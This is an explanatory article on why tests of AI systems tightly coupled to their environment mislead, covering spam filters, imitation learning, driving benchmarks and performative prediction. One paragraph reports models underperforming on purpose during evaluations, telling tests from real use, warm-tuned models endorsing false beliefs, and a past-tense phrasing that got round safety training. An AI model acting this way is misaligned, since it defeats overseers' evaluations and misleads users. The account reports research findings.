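# AI systems tightly coupled to their environment, and why their test results may not carry over to deployment

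## What it means for an AI system to be tightly coupled to its environment

An AI system is tightly coupled to its environment when its outputs quickly change the conditions it continues to operate in. A recommendation system changes what people watch and later learns from what they watched. A trading program moves the prices it reads. Before release, developers often test such systems on recorded data, which does not change in response to the system's outputs. The test results can be accurate for that data but poorly predict what happens after release.

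A system's *operating environment* is everything it exchanges inputs, actions or resources with once deployed, including software, people, institutions and other AI systems. For a large email service's spam filter, that means the mail servers, the people who read the mail, honest senders, spammers, and outside groups that circulate lists of suspicious internet addresses.

### A spam filter and its surroundings

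*Spam and the Ongoing Battle for the Inbox* (Goodman, Cormack and Heckerman, 2007) describes the early history of spam filters at Microsoft. The first product's filter was built from email that 20 users had collected and labelled by hand, and it ran for many months without an update. Words such as "free" and "money" remained good signs of spam. Then filtering spread, and spammers learned which words to leave out. In 2003, 5% of the spam sent to Hotmail, Microsoft's email service, disguised telltale words by writing letters as numeric web-page codes. Filters began to look for the codes, and by 2004 the share had fallen to zero. Over the same period, the share of spam that broke up words with invisible tags rose from 7% to 15%. This trick had many variants, some of them hard to detect.

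*Coupling* is the degree to which a change in one part of a system forces a change in another. It is tight when the effect is fast and there is little slack to absorb it. Microsoft's first spam filter was loosely coupled to the spammers, who hardly changed their messages in response. Later the coupling became tight. Goodman and colleagues had techniques that worked well on a broad range of old email, but spammers adapted to them within a week of deployment. It is less clear whether the spammers were gaining ground. In a public trial of old and new filters, the age of the email made no material difference to performance, so spammers may just have been rotating from one trick to another.

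A *feedback loop* is a chain in which a system's output alters its own later input. The "Report Spam" button is part of one. Help Net Security's *Feedback loops in the fight against spam* explains that filters can adapt only when they receive new details about what to block, and that user reports supply them. Users report spam that slips through, the provider uses the reports to update the filter, and less of that spam slips through. This loop is *damping*, because deviations shrink. A loop can also be *amplifying*, meaning that deviations grow. Suppose the filter wrongly files a shop's newsletter as spam. Few recipients look in the spam folder, so few correct the mistake. If the provider treats every message that nobody rescued as confirmed spam, the next version of the filter will classify the newsletter as spam with higher confidence and may do the same to similar newsletters. An excess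 of 100 misfiled messages falls to 50 and then 25 if each turn of the loop multiplies it by 0.5, but rises to 150 and then 225 if the multiplier is 1.5. Damping can be unwelcome, as when spammers react to a better filter and bring its success rate back down.

One component, person or organisation has a *dependency* on another if it fails or degrades when the other does. Many spam filters, for example, rely on shared blacklists of addresses known to send spam. When an honest sender inherits a listed address, filters that use the list can lose that sender's mail, even though nobody has changed the filters. This doesn't require a feedback loop, because the harm passes only from the list to the filters and their users.

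### Perrow's two dimensions

The sociologist Charles Perrow made coupling central to the study of accidents in the book *Normal Accidents* (1984), which grew out of the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Four things failed there, three of which had happened before. Operators could easily have handled any one alone, but the four interacted in a way nobody had foreseen. Perrow traced accidents of this kind to two properties of the system.

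According to Perrow's encyclopedia article *Accidents, Normal* (2001), a system is tightly coupled when its processes cannot wait, its steps must happen in a fixed order, there is only one way to reach the goal, and the only spare people or supplies are those the designers provided. In a dam, which is tightly coupled, nothing isolates a failed component, so its failure causes others to fail. A university is loosely coupled because a colleague can stand in for an absent teacher, students can take courses in a different order, and the administration can delay or retract a bad decision.

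The other property is whether the parts interact in a linear or a complex way. An assembly line is linear, so a failure in the middle does not combine unexpectedly with a failure near the end. A chemical plant may have complex interactions because it uses waste heat from one stage to warm an earlier or later one, so trouble in one stage can turn up in another that seems unrelated.

A system can be tightly coupled without being complex, and the reverse is also possible. By Perrow's account, the dam is tightly coupled but linear, while the university is complex but loosely coupled. AHRQ PSNet's *Normal Accidents*, a note on the book from a US government patient-safety site, makes the same distinction within health care. It describes many health care organisations as complex but only hospitals as tightly coupled, because a process once begun there must finish within a certain time. Systems with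 both properties are dangerous because small failures combine in ways the operators do not understand and have no time to work out. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (Williams and Yampolskiy, 2021) applies this to AI and argues that giving AI components a broader role makes the whole system harder to understand, and so increases the number of such accidents.

Perrow thought accidents were inevitable in complex, tightly coupled systems. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, call this too pessimistic, but they keep his two dimensions, complexity and coupling. Their discussion of air traffic control shows that designers can choose, at least in part, how tightly a system is coupled. In their account, air traffic control is as safe as it is because its designers deliberately decoupled it. Controllers divide the airspace into sectors,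 limit and control the handover of aircraft between them, and keep planes far enough apart that someone has time to correct a mistake.

### What a test estimates

Let $\theta$ stand for the system, $z$ for one case it meets (an email together with its correct label, say), and $\ell(z,\theta)$ for the loss, a number that records how badly the system does on that case. A conventional test draws $n$ cases from a fixed distribution $D_{\text{test}}$ and averages the losses. With enough cases the average settles on

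$$R_{\text{test}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{z\sim D_{\text{test}}}[\ell(z,\theta)].$$

After release the cases come from a distribution that depends on the system, $D(\theta)$, and the quantity of interest is

$$R_{\text{dep}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{z\sim D(\theta)}[\ell(z,\theta)].$$

*Partially Performative Prediction* (Lee and Zrnic, 2026) starts from this second expression, which comes from research on performative prediction, where predictions change the distribution of the outcomes they predict. $\theta$ appears twice in the expression, once as the system being evaluated and once as a cause of the cases used to evaluate it.

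Whether a test result carries over to deployment depends on its *external validity*, the extent to which a result obtained in one setting holds in another. Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026), in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, ask whether evidence extends to the people, circumstances, time periods and workflows of actual use. Machine-learning systems are usually scored on their accuracy on data held back from training. Using that score to predict performance in deployment assumes that the training data and the deployment environment have identical distributions, but Tan, Taeihagh and Baxter (2022), in *The Risks of Machine Learning Systems*, point out that this is often untrue. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) concludes that a claim about a system should include the conditions of use. The paper treats evidence that an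 automated car drives safely as evidence about particular roads, weather and traffic, and requires more evidence for any wider claim.

### Why more test data does not close the gap

It helps to split the gap between the measured loss $\hat R$ and the loss in deployment into three parts. Let $R_0(\theta)$ be the loss on the cases the system would meet in its real setting if its own presence changed nothing. Then

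$$R_{\text{dep}}-\hat R=\underbrace{(R_{\text{test}}-\hat R)}_{\text{sampling error}}+\underbrace{(R_0-R_{\text{test}})}_{\text{difference of setting}}+\underbrace{(R_{\text{dep}}-R_0)}_{\text{induced shift}}.$$

As the test grows, the sampling error shrinks and the other two terms stay the same. If a filter misjudges 2% of the messages in an archive, the standard error of that figure is about 0.14 percentage points when the test uses 10,000 independently drawn messages, and about 0.014 when it uses a million.

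The test setting differs from the deployment setting when the test cases come from the wrong place or time. Tan and colleagues give the example of a driverless car that learned from Swedish data and then meets kangaroos in Australia. More data from Sweden would not prepare it for them. Spam research has a similar problem because the proportion of spam varies. Fawcett (2003), in *"In vivo" spam filtering*, noted that the share of spam in research datasets ranged from 16.6% to 88.2%, and that one person's daily share varied between 32% and 90% within a month. A filter that performs better than another when 80% of the mail is spam may perform worse when only 40% is.

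The setting can also change over time, and it matters whether the system caused the change. An *outside shift* would have happened without the system. In April 2003, for example, advertisements for playing cards showing "Iraq's Most Wanted" flooded inboxes and soon subsided, for reasons unrelated to spam filters. An *induced shift* is a change in the data that the system's own deployment causes, such as the odd spellings spammers adopted to get past filters. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2026) makes the same distinction for a hospital, where an ageing population is an outside shift and a change in patients' arrival patterns caused by a triage system is an induced shift.

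In practice the two usually come mixed. In Lee and Zrnic's model the distribution at time $t$ is

$$D_t(\theta)=(1-\alpha_t)\,Q(\theta)+\alpha_t P_t,$$

where $Q(\theta)$ is the part that responds to the system, $P_t$ is the part that moves for outside reasons, and $\alpha_t$, between 0 and 1, sets the proportions. Suppose half of the mail takes no notice of the filter, which gets 2% of it wrong, and half comes from senders who have rewritten their messages to beat the filter, which gets 10% of that wrong. The error rate in use is 6%. The archive test still gives 2%, and a larger archive gives it to more decimal places.

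Mukundan and colleagues show that when two explanations imply the same observations, more observations of the same kind cannot decide between them. Their argument is about hidden traits and causes, but it also applies to the archive. Suppose spammers will either ignore a new filter or defeat it within a week. The mail recorded before release could be identical in both cases. To tell which case is true, someone has to observe how senders respond, or have good independent grounds for predicting it.

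When a system barely affects its cases, the induced term is close to zero, and a large recorded sample from the right setting is still a good basis for forecasting performance. Fybish and Susnjak note that feedback loops are less common in weather prediction than in product recommendation or medical diagnosis.

### The evaluation gap in general-purpose AI

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment by over 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, draws on evidence published before December 2025. It treats the "evaluation gap" as a central problem for general-purpose AI, meaning systems such as chatbots that can do many kinds of task. This term means that a system's test results before release do not reliably predict how useful or dangerous it will be in practice. Tests often seem to overstate usefulness. They can also understate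 danger, because some models underperform during evaluations, and it has become more common for models to distinguish a test from real use.

Bengio and colleagues give three reasons for the gap between test results and deployment. First, many benchmarks, the standard sets of test questions, do not measure the ability they are meant to measure. A multiple-choice format, for instance, lets a model reach the right answer by a shortcut. Second, good benchmark scores do not reliably predict behaviour in use. In one study they cite, language models tuned to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing false beliefs or giving unsafe medical advice, yet scored about as well on benchmarks as more reliable models. In another, models with strong benchmark results still gave unsafe or ambiguous clinical answers across more than 300,000 real interactions. Third,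 nobody can list in advance every way a model might fail. For example, putting a harmful request into the past tense got round some models' safety training.

This is good evidence that a gap exists between test results and deployment, but much weaker evidence that coupling causes it. A multiple-choice shortcut would inflate a system's score even if the system had no effect on the world. The problem with the warm-sounding models seems to come from a difference in setting, and better-chosen test conversations might have exposed it before release. The report does not estimate how much of the gap comes from systems changing their surroundings, and doing so requires looking at the mechanisms separately.

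### The routes by which coupling defeats a test

Four of these mechanisms change the cases a system encounters. Its actions can affect what it sees next. For example, a car that drifts towards the kerb must then steer from a position that is rare in data recorded from careful human drivers. Its predictions can also change the outcomes, as when a bank's model marks an applicant as a likely defaulter, the bank charges a higher interest rate, and the extra cost causes the default. The system can learn from data it has shaped. The same bank sees repayment records only for loans it granted, so its next model learns nothing directly about the people turned away under the last one. Finally, people or other programs with something to gain can adapt to the system, as the spammers did.

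Coupling can also make a mistake more harmful, even when the cases the system handles stay the same. A fault in one component can spread to working components that depend on it. Many copies of one model can also fail together, a risk that Bengio and colleagues connect with the small number of models now underlying applications in healthcare, finance and education. Average loss does not capture this risk, because it is the same whether a thousand copies fail on scattered days or all on one day. Human reliance can also make mistakes more harmful, because people stop checking for them. People who have just installed a spam filter look through the spam folder and rescue legitimate messages, but after a year without trouble many will have stopped looking and will lose any message the filter wrongly puts there.

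## When a system's own actions decide what it sees next

Many automated cars and robots learn by imitation. Engineers record an expert, such as a careful human driver, and train a *policy*, a program that chooses an action for each situation, to reproduce what the expert did. The obvious way to test the policy is to compare the steering angles it proposes with the human's on more recordings of the same kind. The next camera image comes from the recording whatever the policy proposes, so this is an *open-loop test*, in which the system's outputs have no effect on what it sees next. In a *closed-loop test*, a real or simulated car carries out the steering, so the next image depends on where the policy has steered the car.

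Suppose the policy steers slightly too far to the right on a bend. The open-loop test counts this as one small error, and the next image shows the car back in the middle of the lane, because that is where the human drove. On the road, the next image shows the kerb closer than before. Careful drivers rarely get that close, so the training data contains few examples of steering away from the kerb, and the policy's next choice is more likely to be wrong. Another wrong choice moves the car to a position that is even rarer in the data. *Compounding error* is this process, in which each mistake leads to situations where further mistakes are more likely. It is a form of induced shift, since a better driver on the same road would have produced different images.

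### How one mistake turns into many

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that compounding errors can make the total loss grow with the square of the task's length. In their setup, a task has $T$ steps, each with a loss between 0 (no harm) and 1 (complete failure), and $\varepsilon$ is the probability that the policy picks a different action from the expert in a situation taken from the expert's own runs. An open-loop test measures $\varepsilon$, so the natural forecast is $T\varepsilon$ mistakes over the whole task.

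Until its first mistake, the policy has done exactly what the expert would have done. It has therefore met only the kind of situation that the test covered, and the error rate $\varepsilon$ applies. The chance that it has made a mistake by step $t$ is at most $t\varepsilon$. After a mistake the test result offers no guarantee, so the argument assumes the worst, which is a cost of 1 at every remaining step. Adding up the steps gives

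$$\text{extra cost}\;\le\;\sum_{t=1}^{T}t\,\varepsilon\;=\;\varepsilon\,\frac{T(T+1)}{2}\;\le\;T^2\varepsilon .$$

Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, give a version that is easy to work through with numbers. The probability that the first error comes at step $t$ is $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)^{t-1}$. If the policy is lost from then on, it fails at that step and all later ones, which makes $T-t+1$ failures. The expected number of failed steps is

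$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)^{t-1}(T-t+1).$$

With an error rate of 1% per step and a task of 20 steps, the open-loop test gives $20\times0.01=0.2$ expected errors per run. In deployment the expected number is 1.97, about ten times as many. About 82% of runs still have no errors, but the other 18% average around 11 each.

Mistakes add much less to the total cost if they can be undone. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2011) defines $u$ as the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. The bound comes from comparing a run that the expert controls throughout with runs in which the policy controls the first step, then the first two, and so on. Each extra step under the policy's control adds at most $u$, and only if the policy disagrees with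 the expert at that step. If the policy's average chance of disagreeing is $\varepsilon$, the extra cost over a run of $T$ steps is therefore at most $uT\varepsilon$. When the expert could always get back to normal within a few steps, $u$ is small and does not depend on $T$, so the extra cost grows only in proportion to the length of the task.

The table applies both results to an error rate of 1%. Its last column assumes that each mistake costs at most three steps.

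| Steps in the task | Errors in the open-loop test | Failed steps if the first error is final | Failed steps if each error costs at most three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.2 | 1.97 | at most 0.6 |
| 40 | 0.4 | 7.2 | at most 1.2 |
| 200 | 2 | 114 | at most 6 |

Doubling the task from 20 to 40 steps doubles the open-loop figure, but it almost quadruples the number of failures when the system cannot recover from an error. The growth has slowed by 200 steps because a 200-step run can have at most 200 failures.

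The last column depends on more than a forgiving environment. In the recovery result, $\varepsilon$ is the error rate in the situations that the policy brings about. An open-loop test measures the error rate in the situations that the expert brings about, and that rate may be much lower. A car on a wide, empty road has room to recover from a drift, but the room helps only if the policy can steer the car back.

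### Training on the policy's own states

Ross and colleagues tested this with a racing game, Super Tux Kart, on a track floating in space, where a badly steered kart falls off. A simple controller learned to steer from the game's images by imitating a human driver. With ordinary imitation, training on more of the human's laps did not reduce the number of falls per lap. Most of those laps were very similar, and they did not teach the controller how to recover from its own mistakes.

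Their remedy, DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"), changes where the data come from:

1. The expert performs the task, and a first policy learns from the recording.
2. The policy performs the task, mistakes included.
3. The expert labels each situation the policy got into with the action the expert would have taken there.
4. These examples join the earlier ones, a new policy learns from the whole collection, and the cycle repeats from step 2.

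With one lap of new data per round, the kart almost never fell after five rounds and never fell after fifteen. With a method from Ross and Bagnell's earlier paper, which blends in new policies gradually, the kart still fell about twice per lap after twenty rounds.

A similar failure occurred in Super Mario Bros., where the expert was a planning program with full access to the game's internal state. The expert always jumped well before it reached an obstacle, so the demonstrations never showed it pressed against one. The imitator often ended up in that position and stayed there. Extra demonstrations did not help. Under DAgger, the imitator got stuck in early rounds, the expert labeled those positions, and the imitator learned to get free.

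Errors compounded much less when the same team tested handwriting recognition. Their program read a word letter by letter, using its guess at the previous letter to help with the next. It got 83.6% of letters right when it was always given the correct previous letter in training, and 85.5% when it was trained on its own guesses with DAgger. A wrong guess affects only a small part of the next input, because the image of the next letter stays the same. The coupling is weak, so the gap between the two training methods is only about two percentage points.

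DAgger needs an expert who can say what to do in situations the expert would never have got into, and somewhere safe for a half-trained policy to make mistakes. Even with both, success is not guaranteed in general. Rajaraman and colleagues proved that for any learning method there is some task on which the learner's shortfall relative to the expert grows with the square of the task's length, $T$, even if the learner can consult the expert during its own runs. With a limited number of runs, some situations never come up in training. When one comes up later, the learner has to guess, and in the hardest tasks it cannot recover from a wrong guess. This is a worst-case result, and the kart shows that an ordinary task can be far from it. Rajaraman and colleagues also found that when the expert is consistent, a learner that knows exactly how each action changes the situation can do better by a factor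 of at least $\sqrt{T}$.

Developers of automated cars now use the same idea. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) surveys how developers refine driving policies after imitation learning and traces several current methods back to DAgger. The policy drives, usually in simulation. A stronger "teacher" system labels the situations the policy reaches, and the policy retrains on these labeled situations. Most systems combine the labels with rewards for safe and comfortable driving.

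### When actions are continuous

In the results so far, an action is either right or wrong, which suits a game with four buttons. But a steering angle or the force of a robot's grip can take any value, so a learner almost never matches the expert exactly and has to be judged by how large its errors are and whether they grow.

Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, proved that a learner's errors can grow exponentially even in a system that looks safe. Their systems are stable, which means that the effect of any disturbance dies away quickly, both when nobody is steering and when the expert is. The expert always takes the same action in the same situation, and similar actions in similar situations. The learner receives $n$ demonstrations but does not know how actions change the situation, and it cannot practise or ask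 the expert questions. It must also produce a "simple" policy, one that responds smoothly to the current situation alone and whose random variation, if any, is the same in every situation.

Under these conditions there are tasks where the learner can reach a small error $\varepsilon_n$ on the expert's own situations, up to a constant factor, but where its error when it acts is at least

$$C\,\min\{1.05^{\,T}\varepsilon_n,\;c\}.$$

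The constants $C$ and $c$ do not depend on task length. The factor $1.05^{\,T}$ doubles about every 14 steps and reaches roughly 130 after 100 steps. The growth stops at a ceiling set by $c$, which is lower for policies that may react more sharply to small changes.

The proof uses two possible worlds, each with its own expert. The corrections that keep one world steady make the other unstable, and the learner cannot determine from the demonstrations which world it is in. Doing nothing would be safe in both, since both are stable when left alone, but it would imitate either expert poorly. Any simple policy that imitates well therefore destabilises one of the worlds, where small errors then compound. In a simulation of such a system, leaving the controls at zero caused larger errors at first than the learned policies did, but those errors did not build up, and zero control eventually did better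 than all the learned policies.

The theorem shows that such tasks exist, but not how common they are. The error growth may also be avoidable when any one of the theorem's assumptions doesn't hold. In the same simulation, a policy that committed to four or eight actions at a time (action chunking) built up less error than one that chose a new action at every step. So did a diffusion policy, which draws its actions at random from a learned distribution whose shape can vary with the situation. Demonstrations that spread widely enough around the expert's usual path also keep the error under control, because they cover the states that a slightly wrong policy reaches. This works even if the system is unstable when left alone, as long as the expert keeps it steady. Without such a spread, no method that learns only from demonstrations can rule out exponential error growth in an unstable system.

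*Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues, August 2026) suggests that compounding is a smaller problem in practice than this theory might imply, at least when data are plentiful. Robot builders often use action chunking, and a common explanation is that it limits compounding errors. Zeng and colleagues tested that explanation on a simulated robot that screws a leg onto a table, using policies that could see only the two most recent camera frames. If compounding were the main reason for chunking, a policy whose training data better covered its own mistakes should do best when it observes again after every action. With just 100 demonstrations from a scripted expert that reacted only to its current observation, the best policy carried out four actions between observations, a sign that compounding mattered. From 200 to 1,000 demonstrations, extra data made little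 difference to the best interval.

Whether the expert relied on memory mattered more. Human demonstrators pause, hesitate and line things up several times, and a policy given only two frames has no record of how long it has been pausing. Three rounds of a DAgger variant, each with 40 corrected runs, fixed missed insertions but not this endless hesitation, because the corrections contained the same hesitations. Giving the policy a longer memory helped. With 1,000 demonstrations, the best long-memory policy succeeded in 93.2% of attempts, compared with 90.6% for the best two-frame policy. This evidence about why chunking helps comes mostly from one simulated task, and it doesn't measure what share of all failures came from compounding errors. It does show that a robot's closed-loop failures can look like compounding errors but need a different fix.

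### How well open-loop driving scores predict closed-loop driving

The traditional open-loop score for a driving system is *displacement error*, the average distance between the path the system proposes and the path the human drove. It is easy to compute and repeatable, but a system can do well on it without being able to drive. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) recall in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* that a simple network that knew only the car's own speed and acceleration, and had no view of the road, once matched the best open-loop results on a standard dataset. In a 2023 planning competition, the entry with the best open-loop score drove poorly in closed loop. Displacement error also ignores differences that passengers would notice. Yang and colleagues point out that two paths can be equally far from the human's even though one is smooth and the other includes hard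 braking for no reason.

In May 2026 Wang and colleagues compared the published open-loop and closed-loop scores of the same driving systems. The closed-loop scores came from Bench2Drive, a benchmark of 220 short routes in the CARLA simulator, where other road users react to the car. Its driving score multiplies the share of the route completed by penalties for infractions, such as 0.6 for hitting a vehicle and 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian. They compared the rankings using Spearman's $\rho$, which is 1 when two measures put the systems in the same order, −1 when the order is reversed, and near 0 when the orders are unrelated. A useful error measure should have a $\rho$ close to −1 with the driving score, because systems with lower error should drive better.

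For displacement error, they report a correlation with driving score of $\rho=-0.36$ across seven systems, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The seven pairs of numbers they print give a weaker correlation, about −0.14. UniAD had the smallest displacement error but the second-worst driving score (37.7). Hydra-NeXt had the best driving score (65.9), although three other systems had smaller displacement errors.

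A different open-loop test did far better. NAVSIM also starts from recorded drives, but it scores what would happen if the car followed its planned path for four seconds:

$$\text{score}=NC\times DAC\times\frac{5\,TTC+2\,C+5\,EP}{12}.$$

$NC$ stands for avoiding collisions that are the car's own fault, $DAC$ for staying on the drivable area, $TTC$ for keeping a safe time gap before any collision, $C$ for comfort and $EP$ for progress along the route. Because $NC$ and $DAC$ multiply everything else, an at-fault crash reduces the score for that scene to zero. The test is still open-loop, because other cars follow their recorded paths whatever the tested car does, and the system never has to replan from where its own path has taken it. Across eight systems, this score correlated with the Bench2Drive driving score at $\rho=0.90$. An open-loop test can evidently rank systems quite well if it checks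 where a path leads rather than how closely it resembles a human's.

The rankings did not match perfectly. SafeDrive came third of eight systems on NAVSIM and fifth on Bench2Drive, even though it had the best marks for avoiding collisions, staying on the road and keeping a safe time gap. Wang and colleagues attribute the drop to excessive caution. They say a slightly slow car loses almost nothing over four seconds, but over a whole route it can miss a green light, wait through the red and run out of time. A car that always keeps its distance may also never find a gap in traffic that reacts to it.

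The idea that SafeDrive dropped in closed loop because the effects of excessive caution compounded is a conjecture, and the paper's own data don't support it well. SafeDrive had the third-best progress score of the eight systems, ahead of Hydra-NeXt and VADv2, the two that overtook it in closed loop. The version of Bench2Drive used for this comparison also relaxes the time limit and reports slow driving separately, without deducting penalties for it from the driving score. Chance could account for part of the drop, since the same system's driving score can vary by about 5 points between runs, and SafeDrive trailed the two systems by 7 and 9 points.

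The comparison also covers only eight systems, so the 95% confidence interval around the correlation of 0.90 is wide, running from roughly 0.55 to 0.98 by the usual approximation. The systems differ in their cameras, laser sensors, networks and training data as well as in how they plan, so the comparison cannot isolate what makes a system drive well. Closed-loop performance may be easier to predict among variants of one design. Wang and colleagues cite a Waymo report in which open-loop error and closed-loop failures both fell along regular curves as the company scaled up a single family of models. Bench2Drive is a simulator, so these figures don't establish how well either score predicts driving on real roads.

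A second survey from 2026, *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* by Guan, Liu and colleagues, concludes that displacement scores alone are limited evidence of safe driving. Wang and colleagues' comparison is small but supports that conclusion. It gives much less reason to dismiss open-loop tests in general.

### Language models that read their own mistakes

A chatbot or software agent built on a language model also produces part of its own input, because its earlier answers stay in the *context*, the text the model reads before writing its next answer. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) studied what happens when that text contains mistakes.

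Each model received a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. In every turn the model was given one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The dictionary stayed in view and the instructions never changed, so the task required no outside knowledge or planning. All but the two smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn, but the best of them, the 32-billion-parameter version of the open model Qwen3, had less than an even chance of completing 15 turns without an error. A model with a constant accuracy of 99% per turn would have about an even chance of completing 69 turns without an error, since $0.99^{69}\approx0.5$.

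The model's accuracy per turn fell as the task went on. The researchers marked a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even when that total was wrong, so an old error carried forward did not count again. One possible cause of the decline was the length of the context. Another was that the model's own mistakes led it to make more, which Sinha and colleagues call *self-conditioning*.

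To separate the two, they replaced the model's earlier answers in the history with artificial ones that contained a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100. With an error-free history, any loss of accuracy must come from length. Smaller models lost accuracy in this condition, but the largest, with more than 200 billion parameters, remained nearly perfect. As the share of errors rose, accuracy at turn 100 fell, even in the largest models. An error-free history resembles an open-loop test, because somebody else supplies the earlier steps and they are all correct. A large model could pass such a test at turn 100 and still do worse in use, where the earlier answers are its own.

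Sinha and colleagues suggest that this follows from how language models learn. Much of their training is predicting how a text will most likely continue, and a series of wrong answers is likely to continue with another wrong answer. Larger models are better at matching their context, which would explain why size does not help.

Reasoning before answering did help. Versions of Qwen3 trained to do this had stable accuracy at turn 100, even when every earlier answer in the context was wrong. Their written reasoning did not refer back to those answers, and the software deleted the reasoning from earlier turns, so each turn was close to a fresh start. Removing earlier turns from the context also reduced self-conditioning in models that answered directly. Telling a model to check its own answers helped only partly.

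The adding task is artificial, and the models date from 2025. Sinha and colleagues also found self-conditioning in three more realistic tests of AI agents, including one based on online shopping. The effect is harder to isolate in real tasks because they offer many possible actions and often several correct plans. They present their results as observations about the models of the time, which further training might change.

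A follow-up from October 2026, *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026), tested how a single wrong value affects later steps. Serval gave the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3, without reasoning, a ledger of 400 records. For each record, the model had to copy a code, add two numbers and write a counter that went up by one. Without interference, it made no counter errors in 8,000 steps. Serval then changed one of the model's own lines, at about step 100, so that the counter was 10 too high. In all 20 runs, the model kept counting from the false value. The error stayed at 10, so this loop neither amplified nor damped it, but every later counter value was wrong, as in the worked example where the first error is final.

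The same experiment shows what happens when the environment corrects an error. In another 20 runs, a line with the last correct value appeared before each new record, and the model returned to the right count within two steps every time. Serval then made the task harder by placing irrelevant text before every record. Over 200 steps, the counter went wrong in 15 of 20 runs without the reminder and in none with it. Neutral text of the same length did not help, and 19 of 20 runs went wrong. A single reminder after the first error was less reliable. Of the 15 runs that received one, five never returned to the right count and four recovered but later went wrong again.

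These results come from one small model on one simple task, and the reminder was always exact because the experimenter's program knew the right answer. Some real settings provide similarly reliable information. For example, an agent that moves money between accounts can read the current balance from the bank before each transfer instead of relying on the figure it wrote down ten steps earlier. An agent summarising a long negotiation usually has no such record, so if it misreports an early concession, the rest of its summary may build on the mistake.

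## When predictions change the outcomes they predict

Even a model that only makes forecasts can change what happens next, because people act on the forecasts. If a navigation app reports that a side road is clear, drivers switch to it and it fills up. If a video site predicts that a visitor will like a clip and puts it at the top of the page, the visitor is more likely to watch it. Both are cases of performative prediction. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, call the traffic forecast self-negating and the video forecast self-fulfilling.

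An open-loop test cannot detect this effect. The outcomes in past records happened before the new model existed, so nobody could have acted on its predictions.

### From forecast to outcome and back

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, supplied the mathematical framework for this research. Its main device, the *distribution map*, links each model, with parameters $\theta$, to the distribution $D(\theta)$ of cases it will be used on. *Performative risk* is another name for the deployment loss $R_{\text{dep}}(\theta)$, the average loss over those cases. The basic framework leaves out shifts that the model did not cause. It also assumes that the environment has no memory, so deploying the same model twice produces the same distribution.

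Suppose a forecaster publishes a predicted price $\theta$ and buyers react, so that the actual price averages $10+\varepsilon\theta$. Before the first forecast, buyers have nothing to react to, and the price averages 10. A model that predicts 10 is therefore unbiased on records from this period, however many there are.

Now let $\varepsilon=0.5$. When the forecaster publishes 10, the price averages $10+0.5\times10=15$, so the forecast is off by 5 on average. Retraining on the new prices gives a forecast of 15, which moves the average price to 17.5. Each round halves the error, and the forecasts approach 20. A forecast of 20 matches the average price it produces, since $10+0.5\times20=20$.

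| Response $\varepsilon$ | 1st forecast | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10 | 15 | 17.5 | 18.75 | 19.38 | approaches 20 |
| 1.2 | 10 | 22 | 36.4 | 53.68 | 74.42 | grows without limit |
| −0.5 | 10 | 5 | 7.5 | 6.25 | 6.88 | approaches 6.67 |

With $\varepsilon=1.2$, each retraining makes the next error larger. With $\varepsilon=-0.5$, a high forecast lowers the price, so the forecasts alternate between too high and too low, and the errors shrink each time. With $\varepsilon=-1.2$, the forecasts would also alternate, but the errors would grow. In this example, retraining reduces the error when the response is weak enough, whether a high forecast raises or lowers the price.

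### When retraining settles

Developers commonly retrain a model when its performance drops. Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining converges to a single model if

$$\varepsilon<\frac{\gamma}{\beta}.$$

- $\varepsilon$ is the *sensitivity* of the environment, the furthest the data can move when the model's parameters change by one unit. The distance between two distributions is the least average distance that probability has to travel to turn one into the other.
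- $\beta$ measures how fast the slope of the loss, as a function of the model's parameters, can change when the data change.
- $\gamma$ is the least curvature of the loss. When it is large, the loss rises steeply on either side of the best model, and a change in the data cannot move that model far.

The proof combines the three quantities. If two deployed models differ by a distance $d$, the data they produce differ by at most $\varepsilon d$. The slope of the average loss then differs by at most $\beta\varepsilon d$. Since the slope changes by at least $\gamma$ for every unit of distance from the minimum, the two retrained models can differ by at most $\varepsilon\beta d/\gamma$. If $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$ is below 1, each round of retraining brings the model closer to a fixed point $\theta_{PS}$, and after $k$ rounds

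$$\lVert\theta_k-\theta_{PS}\rVert\le\left(\frac{\varepsilon\beta}{\gamma}\right)^{k}\lVert\theta_0-\theta_{PS}\rVert .$$

If the loss in the price example is half the squared error, $\tfrac12(y-\theta)^2$, its slope with respect to $\theta$ is $\theta-y$. Both $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are then 1, so retraining converges when $|\varepsilon|<1$.

Perdomo and colleagues also showed that the theorem needs all its assumptions. For each one, they constructed a case in which retraining never converges without it. The hardest assumption to satisfy in practice may be that a small change in the model never causes a large jump in outcomes, because many institutions act on cut-offs. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) gives the example of school counsellors who offer extra attention to students whose predicted probabilities fall below a fixed threshold. A tiny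 change in a prediction can therefore determine whether a student gets that attention.

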